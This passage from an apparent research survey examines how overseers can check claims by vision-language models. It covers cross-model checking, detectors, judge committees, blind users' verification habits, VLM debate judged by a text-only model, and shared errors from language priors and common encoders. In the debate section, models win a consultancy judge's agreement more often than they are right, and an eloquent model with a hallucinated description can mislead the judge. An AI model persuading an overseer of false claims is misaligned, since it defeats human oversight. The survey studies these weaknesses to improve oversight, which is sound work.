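| Nine image models, human ranking | −10% | 33% | 73% | 98% |
| Nine image models, ranking from two older benchmarks | 44% | 42% | 47% | 50% |
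| Individual images, human marks | 21% | 37% | 37% | 53% |
| Ten video systems, human-written descriptions | 87% | not tested | 89% | 54% |
| Individual videos, human-written descriptions | 66% | not tested | 79% | 31% |

The 98% figure means that the method ranked the nine models in the same order as the human annotators, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. The annotators' ranking was based on marking 3,237 facts in 270 descriptions. With so few models, the figures for self-consistency and UniHD are hard to distinguish from chance, since over a third of random orderings would score at least 33%, positive or negative. The method scored 50% when compared with the ranking from older benchmarks instead.

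The 89% figure comes from a benchmark of 175 videos, which average 14 seconds. Self-consistency alone reached 87%, so asking other models improved the ranking only slightly. Asking them helped more with individual videos. The implicit version did best on images but worst on video, so the results don't show that either way of asking is better in general.

The 98% measures how well the checker ranks models, so an overseer should not read it as the chance that a checked claim is true. Each model's score averages over many sentences, so mistakes about single sentences can cancel out. A checker could misjudge a third of all sentences and still rank nine models perfectly if it misjudged each model's sentences about equally often. The 53% correlation for individual images is closer to the storeroom overseer's situation, but it still averages over all the sentences about an image, while the overseer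 has only one sentence to judge.

### Object detectors as checkers

UniHD splits a response into claims and chooses a tool to check each one, using an object detector for claims about objects. A language model then judges the claims based on the results. Woodpecker, a 2023 method, uses a detector and a question-answering model to check the objects named in a response, then rewrites the response to match their results. The detector receives only an object's name from the response, so the rest of the text can't influence its output. That output is also easy to compare with a claim like "there are two ladders".

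Yang and colleagues examined misclassified image claims and found that detectors often missed small objects. Small or heavily hidden objects were among the main sources of error, so a detector might miss a man crouching behind shelves.

A detector also helps little with broader claims. "The mood is tense" doesn't name an object to put a box around. The detector might find two people and a raised hand, but another model would have to decide whether that amounts to tension. If the claim is that a van passes every twenty minutes, the detector can supply the times when a van was in view. But it handles one frame at a time, so another program has to compare the times, and somebody has to think of looking for vans.

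### Committees and tool-using checkers in 2026

*OmniHallu* combines a detector with votes from several models. For images, the detector checks claims about objects, and three large VLMs each judge claims about attributes, relations and events. For video, software turns each claim into a question, which three models answer. Three smaller audio models judge claims about audio. GPT-5.2 then makes the final decision based on the votes and the evidence.

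The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well a method identifies false claims and how well it identifies correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a verdict that a claim is correct, calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Descriptions of | *OmniHallu* | *OmniHallu* with GPT-4.1 deciding | Best rival | False claims accepted | Correct claims accepted | Likelihood ratio |
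|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 83.0 | 78.4 | 78.9 (UniHD) | 19% | 83% | 4.4 |
| Video | 77.1 | 71.8 | 70.1 (one model checking alone) | 25% | 77% | 3.1 |
| Audio | 74.1 | 67.6 | 66.3 (one model checking alone) | 28% | 73% | 2.6 |

A ratio of 3.1 would move an overseer from even odds to a probability of about 76%. That is much weaker evidence than the ratio of 9 assumed earlier for a single storeroom model, although this system uses several models and a tool. The ratios are rough because the paper's precision and recall figures are slightly inconsistent. They may also overstate the method's performance, since the benchmark kept only samples on which three annotators fully agreed, dropping about 24%.

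Much of the gain came from a stronger model making the final decision. When GPT-4.1 made that decision instead, the system scored slightly below UniHD on images, and its lead shrank to less than two points on video and audio. Removing the vote also lowered scores by about five points on each task, and judging whole responses instead of single claims lowered them by seven or eight. Claims about relations were the hardest to check. Yang and colleagues also note that voting cannot correct an error all the models share. Later sections discuss where such errors come from.

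In SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition, teams had to mark the exact characters in a VLM's response that the image does not support. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 teams sent in more than 600 submissions.

*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that used a committee of five VLM judges based on Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models. Each judge saw the image, the question and the response, so none described the image without knowing the response. The committee marked a character of the response if at least two judges did. On measures comparing its confidence with the annotators' agreement, it ranked first in French, Italian and Chinese and second in English.

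The committee ranked first, but the characters it marked still differed widely from those the annotators marked. Overlap, the characters that both marked as a share of those that either marked, was between 0.45 and 0.53 depending on the language. In earlier tests, the committee's overlap was only 0.02 to 0.03 above that of the best single judge. Part of the difficulty is that the annotators also disagreed with each other. Of the characters that at least one of the three annotators marked, 80% to 86% were marked by only one. Requiring three judges to agree instead of two lowered every score on the final test, because too few judges had marked many of the errors that annotators had noticed.

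Characters marked by more judges also tended to be marked by more human annotators. Where all five judges marked a character, an average of 2.07 of the three annotators had marked it too, compared with 0.11 where no judge did. But characters that no judge marked were by far the most common, and multiplying the averages by the character counts shows that they received about 45% of all the annotators' marks. Some of those marks are debatable, but the figure is a reason not to treat a unanimous lack of objections as confirmation.

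### When a report doesn't mention the claim

Suppose the claim is "no one entered", and a second model describes "a storeroom with metal shelves, a ladder and a closed door". The description does not mention people. The methods above differ on whether to count that as disagreement, as support for the claim, or as no answer.

In the explicit version of CrossCheckGPT, the judge must answer yes or no to whether the description supports the claim. A strict judge would answer no because of the omission. It would also answer no for "a man entered", so the same description would make both claims look false. A lenient judge might infer that the room was empty and answer yes. Vosoughi and colleagues' X-ray checkers disagreed in the same way about findings that a checklist omitted.

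Human descriptions also leave things out. *CrossCheckGPT* used GPT-4 to compare different annotators' descriptions of 39 videos. Of 913 visual facts, another annotator's description supported 62%, contradicted 9%, and neither supported nor contradicted 29%. A strict yes-or-no judge would count the last two groups, 38% of the facts, as hallucinations, mostly because the other annotator had not mentioned them. The reference for the 89% result also came from checking whether human-written descriptions supported each sentence. Both measures in that comparison therefore penalised statements about things the other descriptions omitted, so their high correlation does not show that this penalty is right.

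The implicit version instead accepts a claim by default. If the second model lists no errors in "no one entered", the claim passes, whether or not the model looked for a person. The SHROOM-Visions committee does the same, accepting any text that fewer than two judges mark.

When a detector returns no box for an object, the object is counted as absent. Khayatan and colleagues used this rule to label objects in their own test. If the detector missed a small cap, a VLM that correctly reported the cap would be marked wrong. An empty result is still better evidence of absence than a caption's omission, because the software queried the detector for that specific object.

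How much an omission supports an absence depends on how often the source would have mentioned the thing if it were there. Let *m* be the chance that a report mentions a person when one is visible, and *f* the chance that it mentions one when nobody is. The likelihood ratio of an omission, in favour of no visible person, is

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *m*)

If a captioner mentions a person in 70% of the clips that show one and in 2% of the others, an omission has a ratio of 0.98 / 0.30, or about 3.3. If it mentions a flickering light in 5% of the clips that show one and never invents one, an omission has a ratio of 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, and is almost no evidence that the light was absent. The overseer should therefore weigh the two omissions differently, even when they occur in the same caption.

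A neutral direct question can raise *m*. Suppose that, when asked whether anyone is visible, the model answers yes in 95% of clips with a person and 10% of clips without one. A "no" is then 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely for a clip without a person as for a clip with one. Khayatan and colleagues' results suggest that mentioning a person in the question will produce some false alarms, but the overseer can check those.

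The model should also be able to answer that it cannot tell. *OmniHallu* includes a small checking model that can give this answer and that sends the claims it cannot settle to the full panel. In the storeroom, "cannot tell" might mean that the light was off for an hour. An overseer who counted that hour as a yes or a no would miss that the light was off, which is the most useful part of the report.

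## Does comparing models help a person who cannot see the image?

A blind person who photographs a medicine bottle and asks an app to read the label has to judge an answer about an image they cannot see. Many blind people do this every day. Their habits show how real overseers check a model's claims, and experiments with blind users can test whether other models' answers help them judge those claims.

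### How blind people check descriptions

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in autumn 2023, all but one totally blind. All 26 used Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that reads text aloud and describes scenes. Seven also used Be My AI, which answers questions about photographs using OpenAI's GPT-4.

Participants made many of their checks without another model. An app described one participant's package as a possible ice pop or ice cream bar, but the participant could feel that it was corn on the cob. Another participant's app called a shirt light blue, but the material felt like that of a lavender one. A third called the extension number that Be My AI had read from an office phone and reached the school counsellor instead. Context also helps, especially with text. Someone who hears a web address end in "dot corn" can work out that it should be "dot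 com". Gonzalez Penuela, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, also found that users often already knew a good deal about what they had photographed.

Participants also compared apps, but this did not always settle the question. One photographed a room and got conflicting answers from Seeing AI and TapTapSee, an object-recognition app, about whether it contained a clock or a hat. The participant could not tell which answer, if either, was right. Another knew that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but did not find Seeing AI useful as a second opinion because it was designed to read text and the buttons had symbols.

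When a mistake would have serious consequences, people asked a sighted person. *Say It My Way* (2026) reports the same preference for medication labels and medical reports, though its participants also relied on comparing answers from several AI tools. One participant asked the same app about a color several times, which mainly reveals answers that vary by chance.

Taking a new photograph can help when the picture itself is the problem. If the picture is too dark to read, a second app will probably struggle with it too. But users can be too quick to blame the picture. In interviews for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed errors on their own camera alignment or lighting and did not question the model.

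Blind users have almost nothing to check some claims against. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed avoided using apps to look for stains on clothes. Touch and context are not much help in confirming the absence of stains.

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how well people catch errors without a second model. Twelve blind participants photographed 15 grocery products at home, twice each, and judged whether an app had named them correctly. The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of its errors. When they accepted a wrong name, they were certain or very certain in 84% of cases, compared with 90% for correct names, so their confidence differed little between wrong and correct names.

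Many of the products felt alike, such as cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. One participant noticed a mistake only when the app called two different cans of sparkling water "apricot", since at least one answer had to be wrong. The app was a simple classifier built for the study, so the exact rates will not apply to VLMs. But *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) also found high trust in a description app based on GPT-4o, whose accuracy varied considerably between situations.

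### Nine descriptions instead of one

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, 2025) tested whether seeing several models' answers helps. They recruited 15 blind or low-vision people who already used image-description tools and chose nine images likely to cause trouble. Three involved tasks that models do badly, such as reading numbers from a map. Three were poor photographs of things like a medicine container, and three called for a subjective judgment, such as whether an outfit matched.

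GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every image three times. Their makers have since replaced all three models. Each participant worked through three images in each of three formats:

- one description
- a list of all nine descriptions
- a merged description with a short summary of what the models agreed on, what they disagreed on and what only one of them mentioned

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the third format by breaking the nine descriptions into single facts, grouping facts about the same thing and joining conflicting versions with "or". A table might be described as "marble (3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini) or glass (3 of 3 Claude)".

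Participants had four minutes per image to flag anything that was incorrect, speculative or an opinion. The researchers then checked each flagged claim against the image. A flag counted as true if the claim was incorrect or the image could not confirm it, and as false otherwise. The counts below cover 45 viewings per format.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
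| Flags per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| True flags, incorrect claims | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| True flags, speculative claims | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False flags | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Participants remained selective as they flagged more. True flags rose from 18 with one description to 69 with the list and 91 with the summary. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 22% of flags were false with one description, 20% with the list and 13% with the summary. It is less certain that the summary led to more flags per image than the list, because the paper reports significant differences only between each of these formats and the single description.

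Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred some form of comparison over a single description, and 11 liked the summary best. Most found the full list hard to use, because a screen reader reads one description after another and the listener has to remember where they differ.

The increase in flags overstates how much better people became at catching errors, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one and so probably more false ones. The paper counts what participants flagged but not how many unreliable claims they could have flagged, so readers can't calculate the share they caught. Hong and Kacorri did calculate that share in their study. A stricter test would ask all participants about the claims in the same description but show only some participants the other eight descriptions.

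The fall in perceived reliability is also hard to interpret. The images were difficult, and some loss of trust was justified. Because the test included no easy images, we can't tell whether participants would also have lost trust in entirely correct descriptions.

### What participants did with agreement

When participants had only one description, 13 of their 24 flags were for missing detail and five were for hedged wording such as "appears to be". Neither is a reliable sign of error. One participant judged a description of a bar graph very reliable because it sounded factual, although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

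With nine descriptions, participants relied almost entirely on inconsistency to decide what to flag. It was the reason for 97 of the 101 flags for the list and 112 of the 118 for the summary. This makes sense when two claims conflict, but participants often treated a detail that only one model mentioned as though the others had contradicted it. One participant flagged a correct figure for Romania on a map because some models had left it out, although the map held dozens of numbers and each model had picked a few. In the storeroom, this habit could lead an overseer to discard the only description that mentions a man, as picking the most typical caption would.

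Details that only one description mentions can also be the most useful. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), blind and low-vision participants tried to understand 3D models from scripts that sighted researchers read to them. They could not specify changes well, partly because they didn't know which features to ask about. A second description can mention such features, but the user still has to decide whether to believe it. One of Chen, Iyer and Pavel's participants needed information about a graph's axes, which only one description mentioned, but was not sure it was correct.

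Agreement had the opposite effect. One participant said the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure" because it meant a high level of confidence. The study cannot show whether she was right, because it does not report how often all the models made the same false claim or whether participants ever caught one. Inconsistency prompted 95% of flags, so most participants would probably have missed an error that appeared in all nine descriptions.

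The counts can make agreement look broader than it is, because the nine descriptions come from only three models. Participants could choose to see support as a percentage. In one of the paper's examples, a glass tabletop has 33% support, all of it from Claude giving the same answer three times. One answer from each of three models would also show as 33%. Naming the models avoids this confusion. Five participants liked that format best, while four preferred percentages.

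The overseer also depends on the model that does the merging. For the list of agreements, that model was told to choose one common wording and omit variants, which could hide a small but important difference. In the paper's example of a living room, the summary lists the room's traditional style both as a point of agreement and as something only Claude mentioned.

### Subjective images

None of the nine tasks involved an absence, a long recording or a pattern over time. The subjective questions about three of the images come closest to claims about a whole scene that cannot be checked by pointing to one part of it. Participants received descriptions of a decorated wall, an outfit and an amateur photograph, and were asked whether the wall looked okay, the clothes matched and the picture was pretty.

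On subjective images, flags per image rose from 0.33 with one description to 1.87 with the list and 1.93 with the summary. The summary therefore produced almost no more flags than the list, while on the other six images it raised the total from 73 to 89. Much of the rise on subjective images also came from a different kind of flag, opinions, which participants marked 11 times with each comparison format and once with a single description. They marked 12 incorrect or speculative claims with the list, 13 with the summary, and three with one description. They also made four false flags with each comparison format.

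The researchers did not count the opinions as true or false, since people may disagree about whether an outfit matches. Two models that disagree may both be giving reasonable answers by different standards. Several participants found such disagreement useful in itself, as when asking two friends about a shirt. By comparing answers, they learned that a confident verdict was a matter of taste, which they mostly could not tell from a single description.

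A model may also give conflicting answers when a question is reworded. In an example from Chen, Iyer and Pavel, Gemini answered "Do they match?" by saying that some clothes didn't really match. When asked whether the clothes went well with each other, it called them a fairly standard casual combination. An overseer who gave each wording to a different model could mistake the effect of the wording for a difference between the models' judgments.

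Models can also agree about a whole scene while disagreeing about what is in it. In the living-room example, they agreed that the room had a cozy, traditional atmosphere but disagreed about whether its main piece of furniture was a bed or an armchair. This can happen because a word like "cozy" fits many rooms. An overseer who needs to rely on a judgment like "the mood is tense" could ask each model which details support it, then compare their answers.

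### Text-only judges of models that disagree

Like a blind user, a text-only language model cannot see the image, but it also has no sense of touch or memory of the scene to draw on. Adhikari and Lapata ran an experiment in which such a model judged debates between VLMs that could see the image. The debaters were four small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, each with about seven billion parameters. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

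The questions came from three existing tests and ranged from yes-or-no questions about pictures to visual mathematics. For each pair of VLMs, the researchers kept only the questions that the two answered differently. Each VLM described the image and defended its own answer for two rounds, with access to its opponent's earlier arguments. The judge scored every stated reason for relevance, acceptability and credibility, kept those with full marks, and checked them against the debater's own description. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge questioned a single VLM about its answer.

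The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the questions where each VLM disagreed with another.

| VLM | Its own answer | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

Picking a debater at random would have given the right answer about 42% of the time, based on the average of the first column. After a debate, the judge was right about 59% of the time without seeing any of the images. This is a real improvement, but about four in ten of the judge's answers were still wrong.

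The gain was smallest for the best of the four models, Qwen2.5-VL, where it would matter most. An overseer who knew that this model was the best could have accepted its answers and been right 55.0% of the time. Debate raised this to 60.5%, but questioning Qwen2.5-VL alone achieved nearly all of the improvement. The large gain for Molmo-7B-O is less impressive because siding with a better opponent would also have beaten that model's own 30.7%. Adhikari and Lapata report that both methods gave worse results when one VLM was far more accurate than the other, as with Molmo-7B-O and Qwen2.5-VL on the yes-or-no questions.

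Facing an opponent made it harder for a VLM to win with a wrong answer. In consultancy, every VLM except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. In debate, the VLMs' success rates roughly matched their accuracy.

The researchers had removed every question on which the debaters agreed, so the judge could not have gained from agreement. It gained from what the VLMs wrote, though the experiment does not separate the effect of their arguments from that of the two image descriptions that came with them. An experiment with text-only debates suggests that rebuttal may matter less than hearing both sides. In Arnesen and colleagues' *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were right 68% of the time after hearing one side and 77% after a debate. They did nearly as well as after a debate when they read a case for each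 answer from models that had not seen each other's arguments. Either the debaters rebutted each other poorly or the judges got little from the rebuttals. Two separate reports with reasons may therefore help an overseer almost as much as a debate, without letting either model sway the other.

Evidence from other debates is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a 2024 study covering mathematics, coding, logic and multimodal reasoning found debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than in experiments with hidden stories. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve accuracy.

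Language models acting as judges improved less consistently. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These debates involved no images, and judges could draw on what they already knew about the topic, whereas an overseer has no prior knowledge of what happened in a particular storeroom last night.

A VLM arguing that something is absent may also be at a disadvantage, because Adhikari and Lapata told their judge to treat detailed reasons as more credible. A VLM that wrongly reports an intruder can describe his coat and the shelf he stood beside, and the text-only judge cannot check either detail. A VLM that correctly reports an empty room has fewer details to offer. Adhikari and Lapata did not test this, but they warn that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can mislead the judge.

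If both VLMs report that no one entered, there is no debate at all, and a mistake they share never reaches the judge.

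## Why do separately trained vision models make the same mistakes?

Two companies can train VLMs without sharing any code or staff, and both models may still miss the same intruder because both have learned that storerooms are usually empty at night. The models may also use similar vision encoders or have learned from the same pictures and captions. An overseer choosing a second source needs to know which of these causes matters most, because a different encoder won't help if every model has learned the same assumption from text.

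In *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, Shu (2026) sorted 1,632 errors that VLMs from seven makers made when picking the better of two answers about an image. In 61.5% of these errors, the same model was also wrong without the image. In 22.5%, it had got the disputed detail right but still picked the worse answer, and in 3.0% it had got that detail wrong. A language prior would make a model wrong even without the image, but being wrong without the image does not prove that a prior caused the error.

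### The usual answer

A model that relies on a language prior tends to give the usual answer, which is the same for every model. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this with altered pictures of 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all now superseded. The models made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got none right.

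The animals were one of seven tasks, which also included altered logos, flags and game boards. Across all seven, 17.05% of the answers were correct and 75.7% were the usual answer, so most of the errors were of the same kind. Repeating each experiment five times changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point, so asking one of these models the same question again would probably have exposed few of its errors.

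Newer models do better but still tend to give the usual count of a part when the picture shows a different number. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models chose from four possible counts. Their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, where a majority vote of 25 people was right 97.5% of the time. The usual count made up 77% of the models' errors, compared with the third or so expected if they had guessed among the three wrong options.

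Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored above 60% on the altered pictures. An overseer who picks models for their accuracy on ordinary material therefore learns little about how they handle exceptions.

A shared prior makes a panel of models less reliable than a shared weakness at counting does. Models that miscount will often give different numbers, which the overseer will notice, but models that fall back on the usual count will agree. Suppose each of two models is right on 49.5% of altered pictures and gives the usual count on 39.1%, as in the *CounterCount* averages, and their answers are otherwise independent. They are both right on 24.5% of the pictures and both give the usual count on 15.3%. Ignoring the rarer cases where they make the same unusual mistake,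 they are right 62% of the time when they agree. That is a small gain over one model, even assuming that the models share only an idea of what is usual.

Agreement is less reliable when a part is missing than when one is added. The models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. If a model gives the usual count 65% of the time, it is right at most 35% of the time. When two such models agree, they are right at most 22% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

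Neutral questions are only a partial defence, because the picture alone can prompt the usual answer. Alzahrani and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when they replaced a subject's name with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", but rose by 4.3 points when they blurred everything except the parts to be counted. When Vo and colleagues removed or substantially changed the backgrounds of their pictures, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. The models apparently recognize a familiar thing and then report what they know about it.

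Telling the *CounterCount* models that some pictures had been altered also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason at length before answering raised it by 3.8. The evidence on model size is mixed. In *CounterCount*, larger models did better in every open-weight family except Gemma 3. In the 2025 tests, however, the larger Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models gave the usual answer more often than the smaller ones.

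A prior can also come from the input itself. In one task, Vo and colleagues showed models grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. No model could have memorized these grids from the web. Yet the models correctly counted the marks in the cell that broke the pattern only 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit it.

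### Information that the model has but does not use

A model can give a wrong answer because its vision encoder loses a detail in the image, or because its language part fails to use a detail that the encoder passed on. Adding a model with a different encoder should help if most mistakes come from the encoders, but it may not if they come from the language parts.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question asks about and measured how much the model's answer moved. The tests covered six open-weight VLMs with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability that the model gives to each possible next token *t* when it has the original image, and *q*(*t*) the probability after the blur. The score is

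VSI = Σₜ *p*(*t*) ln(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*))

The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is zero if the blur changes nothing. Zhang calls a model insensitive to an item if the score is below 0.05. With only two possible answers, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80% gives a score of 0.037, so a model can count as insensitive even if its confidence shifts a little.

Depending on the model and the test, 40% to 97% of items fell below the threshold. The models still used images to some extent. When Zhang blurred the whole image for one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% of items fell below the threshold.

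The models also tended to be insensitive to the same items. When items are ranked by VSI for each model, the rankings of two models have an average correlation of 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.51 for models of the same family and 0.37 for models of different families. This correlation does not belong in the formula for effective votes, because it measures shared insensitivity rather than shared error. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the fifth of items with the lowest VSI had an error rate of 10.5% in one test, compared with 0% for the fifth with the highest. In another test, the lowest fifth had the lower error rate, 15% compared with 25%.

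Zhang looked for items to which Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B were all insensitive, and which all three answered wrongly with high confidence. There were 11 in three tests with roughly a thousand questions in total. Zhang shows six of them, and on each one every model gave its wrong answer a probability above 0.99. In two of the six, all three models denied that a clearly visible object was there, which shows that models can confidently agree on an obvious error. Eleven items are too few to give a rate, especially since Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced unreadable answers to two thirds of the questions in one test.

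Why the models ignore the same items is less clear. Zhang suggests that their encoders were all trained in a similar way, by learning to match images with captions, but did not test this. Another possible explanation is the items themselves. A large object stays recognizable to any model under a blur that would hide a small one. Also, in the test that asks whether an object is present, the software found a region to blur for over 97% of the questions. If many of those questions named absent objects, as is usual in such tests, the blurred region was irrelevant to the answer and a model was right not to react.

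The gap in Zhang's title is between what the encoder registers and what the model answers. For 83 items to which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive, a simple classifier reading each model's encoder could tell the blurred image from the original 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's preferred answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the same items. So the encoders registered the blur, but they may not have captured the detail needed for the answer, because a classifier can recognize a blurred patch without identifying what was in it.

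Other 2026 experiments looked for the visual detail inside the models. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave ten older VLMs 493 pictures of things in the wrong color, such as a blue banana. They measured how far a model's internal numbers for the blue banana differed from those for a yellow one. For most of the models, the difference was about as large when the model favored "yellow" as when it favored "blue". Simple classifiers could also identify the color from early layers with nearly equal success in both cases. The gap between the two words' scores in the final layer did predict the answer.

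The ten models combined several encoder designs with language parts from several makers, so no single component explains the failure. The failure was also far from universal, since the smaller InternVL2 model relied on the color in the picture for 58% of the images and Qwen2-VL-72B did so for 96%. A prior about color seems easier to overcome than a prior about legs, although the experiments used different models.

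Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how many errors are of this kind. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 photographs. They then used the model's internal numbers for the part of the image that held the object to check whether the right word, such as "red", ranked above the alternatives in the model's vocabulary. By this measure, LLaVA had the necessary information in 84.4% of its errors and Qwen in 70.0%.

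Because a probe of this sort makes mistakes, they also derived a lower limit. Let *u* be the share of errors in which the information was present but unused, and *n* the share in which the probe finds nothing. The probe finds nothing in at least some of the errors where nothing is there, so *n* is at least (1 − *u*) times the chance that it correctly comes up empty. To estimate that chance, the researchers made the object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and recorded how often the probe then found nothing, *h*. If *h* is no higher than the true chance,

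*u* ≥ 1 − *n* / *h*

The limit is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For Qwen, *n* is 30%, so *h* must have been about 77%. The probe was given the object's location, while the model had to find it, so some of these apparent failures to use information may be failures to find the object.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, arguing that the language part often cannot translate what the encoder supplies because pictures and text organize concepts differently. A linear translation exists only if every sum that holds among the vision part's concepts also holds among the language part's. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the vision part, it must also do so in the language part. In their tests, text models ranked the right answer to an analogy in their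 top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. VLMs built from better-matched parts also had fewer of the known failures, though this correlation could have other causes.

The two accounts may apply to different errors. Veikherman and colleagues' probe found the right word using the language part's vocabulary, so in those cases the translation had already worked. Gideoni and colleagues' explanation is more plausible for relations and abstract concepts, which the probe did not cover. On either account, two VLMs with unrelated encoders could both fail at a later step, even if each encoder had captured the necessary information.

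### Shared encoders

Many VLMs use a ready-made vision encoder. For years the standard choice was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searched for pairs of images that look clearly different but that CLIP encodes nearly identically. In a "CLIP-blind pair", the numbers that CLIP produces for the two images have a similarity above 0.95, while those from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, have a similarity below 0.6.

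The test had 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, for example whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Of the models tested, all now old, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat that. The questions fell into nine types. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, were weak on the types where CLIP was weak, with a correlation above 0.7 for each.

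When a LLaVA model received DINOv2's output mixed with that of its original encoder, it answered more of the visual questions correctly, though a simple mixture made it worse at following instructions. Supplying the two outputs side by side avoided most of that decline. The original encoder was therefore responsible for some of the errors, and two VLMs with the same encoder would be expected to share them.

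The same work tested later CLIP-type encoders, and some of these comparisons help to separate the effects of design from those of training data. In the table, both ViT-L encoders have about 430 million parameters, both ViT-H encoders have about 990 million, and all read images of the same size. Their makers trained them on different data, except that the two MetaCLIP encoders come from one project. Each figure is the number of image pairs, out of 15, that the encoder matched correctly to their descriptions.

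| What differs between the images | OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L | MetaCLIP, ViT-L | MetaCLIP, ViT-H | DFN, ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Presence of a specific feature | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| State or condition | 3 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Quantity | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Position and relations | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Color and appearance | 8 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Physical structure | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
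| Text | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Viewpoint | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Total, out of 135 | 26 | 32 | 34 | 53 |

More than doubling the size of MetaCLIP added two correct pairs. Replacing the larger model with DFN, which has the same design and size, added 19. Training data probably explain much of that difference, though the training methods may have differed too. The comparison with OpenAI's encoder is less fair because the researchers chose the original image pairs to be hard for that encoder.

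All four encoders did poorly on orientation, the presence of a feature, quantity and text, with none getting more than four pairs right in any of these categories. New data improved the encoders, but they stayed weak in the same areas. This is evidence of similar weaknesses, not identical errors, because each category has so few pairs and the results here don't show whether two encoders failed on the same ones.

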